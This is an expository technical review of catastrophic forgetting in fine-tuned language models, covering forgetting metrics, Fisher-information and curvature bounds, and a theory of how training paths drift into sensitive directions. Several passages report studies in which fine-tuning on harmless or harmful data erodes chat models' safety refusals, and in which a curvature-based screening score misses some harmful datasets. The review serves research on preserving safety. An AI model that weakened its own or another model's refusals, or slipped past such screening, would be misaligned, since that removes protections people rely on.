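# How much fine-tuning erodes earlier skills, and when the loss can be bounded

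## Fine-tuning, gradient descent and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a neural network's loss of earlier abilities when it is trained on something new. Psychologists first described it at the end of the 1980s, in networks of about a hundred units that were learning sums. It also happens in large language models. Developers first train these models on a broad body of text (pretraining), then on narrower data (fine-tuning) so that they follow instructions or get better at a subject such as medicine or programming. Fine-tuning usually improves the model at the new task, but often makes it worse at things it could already do.

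### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model uses its weights to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For language models it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0 if p is 1 and about 0.69 if p is 0.5. Logarithms here are natural, so the loss is in nats.

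Training lowers the loss by many small corrections. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight against its slope,

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, a common variant, also rescales the step separately for each weight.

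Forgetting can occur even in a toy model with two weights, a and b. Both start at 0. The old skill has loss a², which starts at 0. The new task has loss (a + b − 3)², which starts at 9 with a slope of −6 in both weights. One gradient step on the new task with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both weights to 0.6. The new loss drops to 3.24, and the old one rises to 0.36. If training continues, the model settles at a = b = 1.5, with a new loss of 0 and an old loss of 2.25. The parameter change, Δθ, is the weights after training minus the weights before, here (1.5, 1.5).

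As gradient descent takes smaller and more numerous steps, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists like gradient flow because they can apply calculus to it directly. Real training can come close to it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish. When the learning rate was already low, lowering it further increased the number of steps proportionally but did not improve performance.

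### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on example answers written by people or another model, and training raises the probability of those answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples an answer y to a prompt x, a checking program or a second model gives it a reward R, and the weights move along R ∇log p(y | x). Implementations usually subtract an average reward from R first, so that better-than-average answers become more likely and the others less likely. Because the model samples the answers itself, RL almost never trains on an answer the model would be very unlikely to write. SFT data can include such answers, and the model may have to change a good deal to imitate them.

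LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers are trained, and it works with either method. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 8, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. Training BA can still change any of the model's outputs, because they are all computed using W + BA.

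### Measuring the loss of a skill

Forgetting, in its basic form, is the loss on the old skill after fine-tuning minus the loss before:

F = L_old(θ_after) − L_old(θ_before).

In the toy model, F is 2.25. For a real model, researchers have to choose data to represent the old skill, and many measure accuracy instead of loss. *InstructReplay* (2026), for example, uses fixed sets of questions from five benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. It measures forgetting as the mean drop in score across the five, counting any gain as zero.

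A third quantity is the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. It is positive exactly when the correct answer is the most likely one. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) count a fact as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any checkpoint they examine during the run.

Loss, accuracy and margin can disagree about the same model. Here is an invented old skill of three questions, each with one correct answer and two wrong ones:

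| Question | Probabilities before (correct; wrong; wrong) | Probabilities after | Loss | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50; 0.45; 0.05 | 0.40; 0.30; 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.92 | 0.11 → 0.29 | right → right |
| 2 | 0.50; 0.40; 0.10 | 0.45; 0.50; 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.80 | 0.22 → −0.11 | right → wrong |
| 3 | 0.50; 0.30; 0.20 | 0.90; 0.05; 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 2.89 | right → right |
| Mean | | | 0.69 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 1.02 | 100% → 67% |

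Average loss fell, so forgetting is negative by the basic definition, yet the model lost a third of its correct answers. On question 1, the correct answer became less probable, but its lead over the nearest rival grew because the rival's probability fell faster. Most theorems work with loss because it varies smoothly with the weights, whereas people who use the model notice wrong answers. A limit on average loss therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular answer stays correct, but keeping the loss on a single question below 0.69 does, because the correct answer then has more than half the probability and no rival can overtake it.

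If a model loses ten correct answers during fine-tuning and gains ten others, its accuracy stays the same. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that comparing accuracy before and after therefore cannot show how many correct answers were lost. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They count items that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right.

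On multiple-choice tests some of those flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. The share of items that flip from right to wrong by chance is then

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions drops from 80% to 70% and the model gets no new questions right. The raw count of forgotten questions is 10%. Chance accounts for 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this case, which doesn't match its own formula. The correction assumes that guesses before and after are independent. If a model keeps guessing the same way, its answers flip less often than independent guessing would predict, and the formula subtracts too much.

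Even a careful count of answers measures only what a model produces, so it can miss rules the model can still interpret. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the other rules, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

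### KL divergence

One more measure compares the model with its former self and needs no correct answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

with the sum running over all outcomes. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and that afterwards it gives each 0.5. Then KL(before‖after) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. In the other direction the result is 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

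The measured change also depends on the data used. A model may change a lot on prompts from the new task but hardly at all on old ones. Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data. This is linked exactly to the definition by loss if the old data follow the old model's probabilities, because the rise in average loss then equals KL(before‖after). In the yes-or-no example, the loss rises from 0.33 to 0.69, and the difference is again 0.37. Text generated by the old model always meets this condition. Other data may not, and then the loss can fall while the divergence grows. For very small weight changes, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities react to changes in each direction, determines the divergence to a good approximation.

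### From arithmetic facts to the stability–plasticity trade-off

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, describes the founding experiment, which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen published in 1989. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, and then on the 17 "twos" facts. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

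The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. It was large enough to learn all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together, so the forgetting came from the order of training.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the experiment almost at once. They removed the overlap between the two sets, which left 16 sums in each, and reported both error and accuracy. After one pass through the twos, the mean error on the ones rose from 0.038 to 0.734. The number of correct answers fell from 16 to 8.6, and to 2.8 after five passes. To test whether the network had really lost the ones, they retrained it on ones mixed with entirely new "threes". Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes. The network did about as well on the threes over the same five passes, so this speed alone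 is weak evidence that it had retained the ones. Over 25 passes, though, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, so some trace of the old sums had survived.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. As learning went on, the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated. Ratcliff tried several modified networks, but none fixed both problems. In the human memory experiments that French cites, by contrast, people forgot a first list of word pairs gradually as they learned a second.

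French treats forgetting as part of the older stability–plasticity problem, which is that a memory must be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough not to lose the old. A network that stores everything in one shared set of weights is highly vulnerable to this problem, but sharing weights also allows it to generalise. Marek and colleagues argue that learning does not always cause forgetting, and that the trade-off depends on whether the training objective contains anything that protects the old behaviour and whether the model has spare capacity.

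The toy model supports their first point. The weights a = 0, b = 3 solve both of its tasks, which theorists call joint realizability. Training on the new task alone never reaches this solution, because the new loss treats a and b alike. Gradient descent does find it when the old loss a² is added to the objective. Replay, which mixes old data into the new, does the same for real networks. Elastic weight consolidation is meant to have a similar effect without the old data, by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most to the old skill.

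Marek and colleagues compared two small models with different amounts of spare capacity, both pretrained on English and Spanish text. They penalised each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, was close to capacity and improved at Spanish only by getting worse at English. So a model near capacity does have to trade old skills for new ones, but in models with more room, a good part of the forgetting comes from training only on the new data.

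### How to read a bound

An upper bound on forgetting guarantees that the loss will not exceed a given amount. It can be true but uninformative, like an upper bound of 1.3 on a probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. A lower bound guarantees that the loss will be at least a given amount for every method the theorem covers. Marek and colleagues also write that limited capacity "lower-bounds" forgetting, but they are describing a pattern in their experiments and have not proved an inequality.

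The meaning of a forgetting figure depends heavily on whether it is a worst case or an average, and over what. An average rise in loss of 0.1 nats over 1,000 questions could come from a rise of 100 nats on a single question. Other theorems average over random tasks or random training orders, and an unlucky sequence of tasks may cause far more forgetting than that average.

Some bounds hold with certainty and others only with a stated probability. Su and Zhang derive an upper limit on the probability that fine-tuning will make the model forget each fact, and they certify the fact if the limit is below 5%. With limits of 5% each, a model could still forget an average of about three out of 64 facts per run. Promising with 95% confidence that all 64 survive would require their limits to add up to no more than 5%.

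Su and Zhang prove their limits for a linear surrogate, a simplified model in which each margin responds in proportion to the random part of the weight updates. For the language models themselves, which have up to 14 billion weights, the limits are predictions, so Su and Zhang had to test them on fresh training runs. Similarly, a theorem about gradient flow or linear models applies to a large network trained with Adam only as far as the network resembles what the proof describes.

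The evidence on forgetting consists of theorems, controlled experiments, fitted scaling laws, surveys of released models, attempts to recover lost skills, and tests of bounds computed before training. Only theorems can rule out an outcome, and only when their assumptions hold. The other evidence comes from real networks but covers only the models, data and training runs tested.

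## Theorems on small updates and Fisher information

When fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, the rise in the old loss depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. The derivation assumes that the model starts at an optimum for the old skill, the loss is smooth, and the update is small, but real fine-tuning can violate all three assumptions.

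### One gradient step

Write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new losses at the current weights. A gradient step on the new task moves the weights by −η g_new, and Taylor's theorem gives the effect on the old loss:

change in L_old = −η g_old · g_new + ½ η² g_newᵀ H g_new + smaller terms.

H is the Hessian of the old loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a unit vector v, vᵀHv is the curvature along v, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in that direction.

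The first term is gradient interference. The step improves the old skill if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, which makes their inner product positive, and harms it if they point in opposing directions.

The interference and curvature terms both appear in the toy model with old loss a² and new loss (a + b − 3)². The old gradient is zero at the start, so the first step raises the old loss only through curvature, by ½ × 0.1² × 2 × 6² = 0.36. By the second step a is 0.6, the old gradient is (1.2, 0) and the new one is (−3.6, −3.6). Interference now adds 0.43 to the old loss and curvature adds 0.13. So even when a model starts at an optimum of the old loss, interference adds to that loss from the second step on.

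After one new-task step from an optimum of the old loss, the old gradient is roughly −ηH_old g_new, so the size of H_old g_new indicates how strongly later steps will interfere. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested a closely related quantity, H_new g_old − H_old g_new, on small image classifiers that learned one two-class task and then another. Multiplied by η², it approximates the difference in final weights between taking an old-task step then a new-task step and taking them in reverse order. Kwapong computed it during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps, using only a stored gradient and the 20 sharpest directions of the old loss. Where forgetting was slow and the network had learned the old task well, its ranking of the runs correlated with their eventual forgetting at 0.70 to 0.81, and H_old g_new alone did about as well.

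### Why the Fisher matrix measures the curvature

For a whole run, the same expansion applies to the total change in the weights:

forgetting = g_old · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ + remainder,

with g_old and H evaluated at the start. At an optimum of the old skill g_old is zero, which leaves about ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. In the toy model this is exact, because a² has no higher-order terms: ½ × 2 × 1.5² = 2.25.

Under a stronger assumption, H equals the Fisher information matrix, written F from here on. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and let s = ∇log p(y|x). F is the average of ssᵀ over old prompts and over answers that the model itself samples. Differentiating −log p twice gives

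−∇² log p = ssᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

When we average over the answers, weighting each by p, the last term becomes the sum of ∇²p over all answers. Probabilities add up to 1, so this sum is the second derivative of a constant, which is zero, and only F remains. The average of s is zero for the same reason.

If the old data follow the model's own probabilities, then, the old gradient is zero and H = F. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume this. Forgetting is then the KL divergence on old prompts, as explained earlier, and they expand it as

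KL(before‖after) = ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ + O(‖Δθ‖³).

A Fisher matrix computed from new prompts can be zero in a direction even if moving the weights that way ruins the old skill. A small KL divergence on new data, which matters in comparisons of SFT with RL, therefore does not by itself limit forgetting.

The approximation is close for small updates but can be poor for large ones, as the earlier yes-or-no model shows. The model starts with a probability of 0.9 for "yes". If its only weight is the log-odds of "yes", F is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of 0.00045, and the true value is 0.00046. Lowering them by 2.2 brings the probability to 0.5, where the predicted divergence is 0.22 and the true value is 0.37. Raising them by 2.2 brings the probability to 0.988, where the prediction is again 0.22 but the true value is only 0.13. The quadratic formula predicts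 the same divergence for a change in either direction, so for large changes its prediction can be too low or too high.

The Hessian H can differ from the Fisher matrix F even when the gradient is zero. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) splits H into a residual and a Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. *CrispEdit* (2026) notes that the Gauss–Newton matrix equals F for networks with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, which include standard language models. The residual is zero if the predicted probabilities match the data on every prompt. If they match only on average, the gradient can be zero while the residual is not.

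*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) allows either the true Hessian or a stand-in such as F in its analysis. Its "damage" approximates the actual rise in loss only with the true Hessian.

### The largest-eigenvalue bound

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, the eigenvalue λ_i. If Δθ has component c_i along the i-th direction, then ½ΔθᵀHΔθ = ½Σλ_i c_i². Replacing every eigenvalue with the largest one gives the bound that Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used:

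forgetting ≲ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖².

Take an old loss of ½(10a² + 0.1b²), with both weights starting at the optimum, 0. The eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1.

| Move of length 1 | Actual forgetting | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Along a | 5 | 5 |
| Along b | 0.05 | 5 |
| At 45 degrees | 2.525 | 5 |

The bound is exact along a and a hundred times too high along b. It usually gets looser as the number of weights grows. With 1,000 weights, of which one has curvature 10 and the rest 0.1, an update of length 1 in a random direction causes forgetting of 0.055 on average, while the bound is still 5. Springer and colleagues prove a general formula for this average. In n dimensions, expected forgetting for a random direction is ‖Δθ‖²/(2n) times the trace of F (the sum of its eigenvalues), plus a cubic term. Mirzadeh and colleagues also expected the trace to track forgetting better than λ_max if updates spread evenly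 over the eigenvectors.

Fine-tuning updates are not random, though. Springer and colleagues present their random-direction theorem as a baseline that real models violate, since harmless-looking training data can quickly weaken a model's refusals. Their explanation is that training can bend towards sensitive directions, which leads to a fourth-power law.

The units of the weights also affect the bound. If we replace a with A = 10a, the old loss becomes ½(0.1A² + 0.1b²), which has the same curvature in every direction. The bound is then exact for all three moves in the table, although the network and the amount it forgets have not changed. A large λ_max therefore doesn't mean much without the length of the update in the same units.

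Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the bound on Rotated and Permuted MNIST, two series of handwritten-digit tasks. Across networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and dropout, λ_max‖Δθ‖² correlated strongly with forgetting. They also compared ordinary training with a "stable" recipe meant to find flatter minima. On Permuted MNIST, forgetting was 19.4 with ordinary training on both tasks, 12.5 with the stable recipe on only the second task, 4.8 with it on only the first, and 1.6 with it on both. This fits the formula, in which the first task sets the curvature and the second largely sets the distance. The comparison doesn't test the bound's numerical value, and the recipe changes several things at once.

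The sign ≲ hides the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, the remainder is at most M‖Δθ‖³/6, and a true upper bound at an optimum is

forgetting ≤ ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖² + (M/6) ‖Δθ‖³.

With λ_max = 10 and M = 60, an update of length 0.01 gives 0.0005 from the first term and 0.00001 from the second, while an update of length 1 gives 5 and 10. M has to hold everywhere between the old and new weights, so it cannot be found by measuring the curvature at the old weights alone.

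### If the old skill is not at its optimum

Language-model papers often drop the gradient term. For example, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) assumes that pretraining ends near a local minimum. But an exact minimum of the pretraining loss need not be a minimum for each skill. Suppose two skills have losses (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². Their average is lowest at a = 0, where their slopes are −2 and 2. Moving a to 0.1 lowers the first loss by 0.19 and raises the second by 0.21. The sign and size of the slope therefore need to be measured for each skill.

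Kwapong measured this in small image classifiers, 20 steps into training on the new task. In the slow-forgetting runs where the networks had learned the old task well, the old task's gradient was 4–7% as long as the new task's, and the slope term made up 25–35% of the combined size of the slope and curvature terms. In a network with only 78% accuracy on the old task, the old task's gradient was 94% as long as the new task's, and the slope term's share was 57%. In that network, the slope term also predicted forgetting better than the curvature term did, though neither predicted it well (rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.17).

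The slope matters most for small updates. With a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, a move of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0001 through the slope and 0.00005 through the curvature, whereas a move of 1 raises it by 0.01 and 0.5. Shrinking the update therefore makes the expansion more accurate, but it also makes the optimum assumption less safe, because any leftover gradient accounts for a larger share of the change in loss.

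Springer and colleagues say their assumption is stronger than necessary and offer a weaker one, under which the loss rises by at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ − C‖Δθ‖³ for every small parameter change Δθ. The model then no longer has to match the data exactly. But if the loss is differentiable, its gradient must still be zero at the starting point, because otherwise a short enough step downhill would lower the loss by more than the inequality permits.

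### If the loss is not smooth or the update is not small

At a kink, the loss can rise in proportion to the distance moved instead of its square. Moving a from 0 to 0.01 raises the old loss by 0.01 if that loss is |a|, but by only 0.00005 if it is ½a². Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks. Kwapong chose smooth tanh units to avoid them.

For language models, the size of the update is usually the bigger concern. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens. At regular checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation built from the Gauss–Newton matrix and trained on that for up to another 10% of the token budget. From the halfway checkpoint, the approximation predicted the true fall in loss to within 10% for between 0 and 1.9% of the budget, depending on the batch size. From the 90% checkpoint, it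 stayed that accurate for 8.4–10% of the budget. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model. But the learning rate was falling, so the weights probably moved less in the later stretches, and the new tokens came from the same web text as the old ones.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on forgetting. They fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code and computed ½ΔθᵀHΔθ from each run's actual Δθ. This usually overestimated the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but far too high at larger ones and after longer pretraining. So the quadratic term was roughly an upper bound in these models, even without λ_max. No theorem guarantees this, and in the yes-or-no example the same formula gave 0.22 when the true figure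 was 0.37.

Su and Zhang found that making Qwen3-0.6B forget a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any at which they had validated their local model. Adding more terms to the expansion would not necessarily help. They prove that two smooth systems can agree throughout a neighbourhood in value, noise and any number of derivatives, so that measurements there cannot distinguish them, and still differ by any chosen amount in the probability of an event two steps later.

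### How concentrated the curvature is

If a few directions held nearly all the curvature, keeping updates out of them would be enough. Springer and colleagues looked for such a sensitive subspace in chat models, using gradients from 100 safe answers. For each weight matrix, they randomly compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every module, but part of this drop follows from the small sample. An average of 100 matrices of the form ssᵀ, where s is a compressed gradient, has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. So if each answer contributes one gradient, at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero for any network.

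Meterez and colleagues resolved the spectrum of their 150-million-weight model over six orders of magnitude. Many of their spectra had a group of large eigenvalues about as numerous as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The corresponding directions lay mostly in the layer that turns internal activity into token probabilities. A long tail followed, spread across all types of layer, in which the i-th Gauss–Newton eigenvalue was roughly proportional to i^−0.96.

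The eigenvalues fall so slowly that those ranked from 100,000 to a million add up to about as much as those ranked from a million to ten million. For the full Hessian, the exponent was about 0.65, and the first group adds up to less than half as much as the second. Keeping an update out of the top few thousand directions removes the worst case but could leave much of the average curvature.

Some eigenvalues of the Hessian are also negative, so the model is not at a minimum. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. They used Wikipedia text and only ten iterations of their method, and did not know the model's training data, so they call the result indicative. F cannot represent this negative curvature, since its eigenvalues are never negative.

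### Estimating the Fisher matrix

For a model with a billion weights, F has 10¹⁸ entries, so many applications compute only the diagonal, as *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes. This treats the weights as independent. For example, if the old loss is ½(a + b)² and both weights start at 0, raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The diagonal predicts an increase of 1 in both cases. Because it can underestimate the increase, it doesn't give an upper bound.

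A less drastic shortcut, K-FAC, keeps interactions within a layer and approximates them with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, it replaces a Fisher matrix of 16.8 million rows with two matrices of 4,096 rows each. *CurvDelta* (2026) uses this approximation to derive a layer-by-layer version of the eigenvalue bound, ½Σκ_l‖ΔW_l‖², where κ_l is a curvature coefficient for layer l and ΔW_l is the change in its weights. The proof assumes that layers do not interact.

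Granziol and Juarev tested whether the interactions between layers can be left out of the Hessian H. They multiplied H by random vectors v, with and without those interactions. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, leaving them out gave an average relative error in Hv of 0.94. In a 1.3-billion-weight DeepSeek model fine-tuned on code, the error was 1.21. Estimating Hv as zero would give an error of 1. The interactions average out of vᵀHv when v is random, but they may not for a real update. The Fisher matrix F has no negative eigenvalues, so the full ΔθᵀFΔθ is at most the block-by-block value times the number of blocks. Using this as a safe bound with 28 layers makes the bound 28 times looser.

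Computing even a single diagonal entry exactly means averaging over every answer the model could give, which takes one gradient per possible token in a language model. In the yes-or-no example, the squared gradient is 0.01 for "yes" and 0.81 for "no", and the weighted average is 0.09. Sampling one answer gives the right value on average, but any single sample is far off. The "empirical" Fisher uses only the correct answer from the data. If that answer is always "yes", it gives 0.01, one-ninth of the true value.

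van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared such estimates inside elastic weight consolidation, which takes each weight's importance from the diagonal. The networks learned five two-class image tasks from CIFAR-10 in sequence, with 30 runs per method.

| Estimate of the diagonal | Final accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.9% ± 0.7 |
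| Exact, 500 images | 84.6% ± 0.7 |
| One sampled answer per image | 83.8% ± 0.7 |
| Correct answer only | 83.3% ± 0.8 |
| Correct answers, squared after combining 128 images | 83.4% ± 0.7 |
| No penalty | 69.5% ± 1.3 |

The differences between estimates are small compared with the benefit of using any penalty, and given the standard errors they could partly be chance. But van de Ven tuned the penalty's strength separately for each estimate. On the easier MNIST tasks, the version that combines images before squaring needed a strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Tuning can compensate for an error of that size in a penalty, but a bound has no such adjustable factor, so the same error would make its value meaningless.

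Springer and colleagues used their compressed Fisher matrices to score each module's finished update by ΔθᵀFΔθ. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that made models more harmful from the benign ones. It did not clearly flag 100 instruction-following examples that other researchers selected for their effect on safety, although training on them raised the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. With LoRA, the scores showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

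## Theorems on drift along the training path

A fine-tuning update that avoids the sensitive subspace barely harms the old skill, at least while the quadratic approximation holds. But the gradient changes as the weights move, so a path that starts at right angles to the sensitive subspace may later curve into it. Springer and colleagues developed a theory of this curving to explain why chat models often stop refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning on harmless data.

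### Random directions and real updates

Springer and colleagues' formula gives an expected forgetting of about η² Tr F / (2n) for a move of length η in a random direction, where Tr F is the trace of F and n is the number of weights. In a model with a billion weights, for example, 100 directions might have curvature 10 and the rest none. A random move of length 1 would then raise the old loss by 0.0000005 on average, while a move of the same length along one of the 100 sensitive directions would raise it by 5. Springer and colleagues also show that a single random move is unlikely to do much more harm than the average, provided that the sensitive subspace has more than a few dimensions and the curvature outside it is negligible.

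Large models tolerate random changes to their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave its safety score intact at that distance. The score comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and records only whether each answer is safe, so it misses smaller changes in the model's output probabilities. When they searched for the worst direction instead, every ability they tested collapsed after a very short move along it.

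Real fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the weight changes from three fine-tuning runs and scaled each to the length of the random noise. Along the change from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's further-trained version, safety held up about as well as in a random direction. It degraded sooner along the change produced by training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Along the change produced by ten training steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed almost at once, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

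Fine-tuning on harmless data can do severe damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. The share of harmful requests the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. If the random-direction formula held, a random weight change of the same length would be very unlikely to do this.

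Gradients differ from random vectors because they come from features that many tasks share. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that features overlap inside the network, so strengthening a useful one can also strengthen a harmful neighbour. Optimisation also gives gradients structure. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, describe how gradients tend to turn away from the sharpest directions of the new loss at first, then turn towards them, and finally stay closely aligned with them. The old skill degrades only if it is sensitive to some of those same directions.

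### The instability condition

Write g for the gradient of the new loss at the starting weights and H_new for its Hessian there. Under gradient flow the weights start with velocity −g. Differentiating once more gives their acceleration, H_new g, so early in training

Δθ(t) = −t g + ½ t² H_new g + O(t³).

For gradient descent with small steps, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The acceleration term describes how the path bends. Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, H_new g can have one.

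Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace, which the d leading eigenvectors of F span. What Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Concentrated sensitivity.** The d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The new gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
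- **Curvature coupling.** The path bends into the subspace: ‖F^½ P H_new g‖ ≥ γ.

F^½ is the matrix square root of F. It converts a distance into harm, because a small move v raises the old loss by about ½‖F^½v‖². By the expansion above, the sensitive part of the weight change satisfies

‖F^½ P Δθ(t)‖ ≥ ½γt² − √λ_max εt − O(t³).

When ε is negligible, the drift into the sensitive subspace grows as t². Harm grows with the square of the drift, so it is about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the drift by four and the harm by sixteen.

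If g overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift is proportional to t and the harm to t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case. Their theorem concerns data that look safe when the initial gradient is checked.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. The loss on the old skill is 5a², which depends only on a and has curvature 10 in that direction. The loss on the new task is −b + ½ab. Its slopes at the origin are 0 in a and −1 in b, so the first step of fine-tuning changes only b.

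With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent moves b to 0.1 and leaves a at 0. The slope in a is ½b, which is now 0.05, so the second step moves a to −0.005. This second step harms the earlier skill, even though the first gradient was exactly orthogonal to the sensitive direction.

The exact solution of gradient flow here is a(t) = 2(1 − cosh(t/2)) and b(t) = 2 sinh(t/2). For small t, a is about −t²/4, so the old loss is about 5 × t⁴/16 = 0.3125t⁴.

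| t | a | b | Old loss | 0.3125t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.063 | 0.505 | 0.0197 | 0.0195 |
| 1 | −0.255 | 1.042 | 0.326 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | −1.086 | 2.350 | 5.90 | 5.00 |

The approximation is accurate to about 4% at t = 1 but 15% too low at t = 2. Removing the a component from every gradient would prevent all the harm in this example, but removing it from only the first changes nothing. In a real network the sensitive directions can rotate, so Springer and colleagues argue that projection methods must keep updating the subspace they protect.

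### Problems with the proof

In their main text, Springer and colleagues put the harm at order λγ²t⁴. This counts the curvature twice, because γ already contains F^½. The proof in their appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without the λ. In the worked example, γ² is 10 × ¼ = 2.5, and γ²/8 gives the correct 0.3125. An extra factor of λ = 10 would make the estimate ten times too high. An unspecified constant can absorb the extra λ for a single skill, but in a comparison of two skills it would greatly exaggerate the effect of curvature.

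The remainder of the quadratic approximation is a more serious problem. It can be as large as order ‖Δθ‖³, and early in training the weights move about ‖g‖t, so the proof subtracts a term of order t³ from one of order t⁴. At t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative early in training, where the theorem is supposed to apply. The worked example avoids this only because 5a² has no cubic terms.

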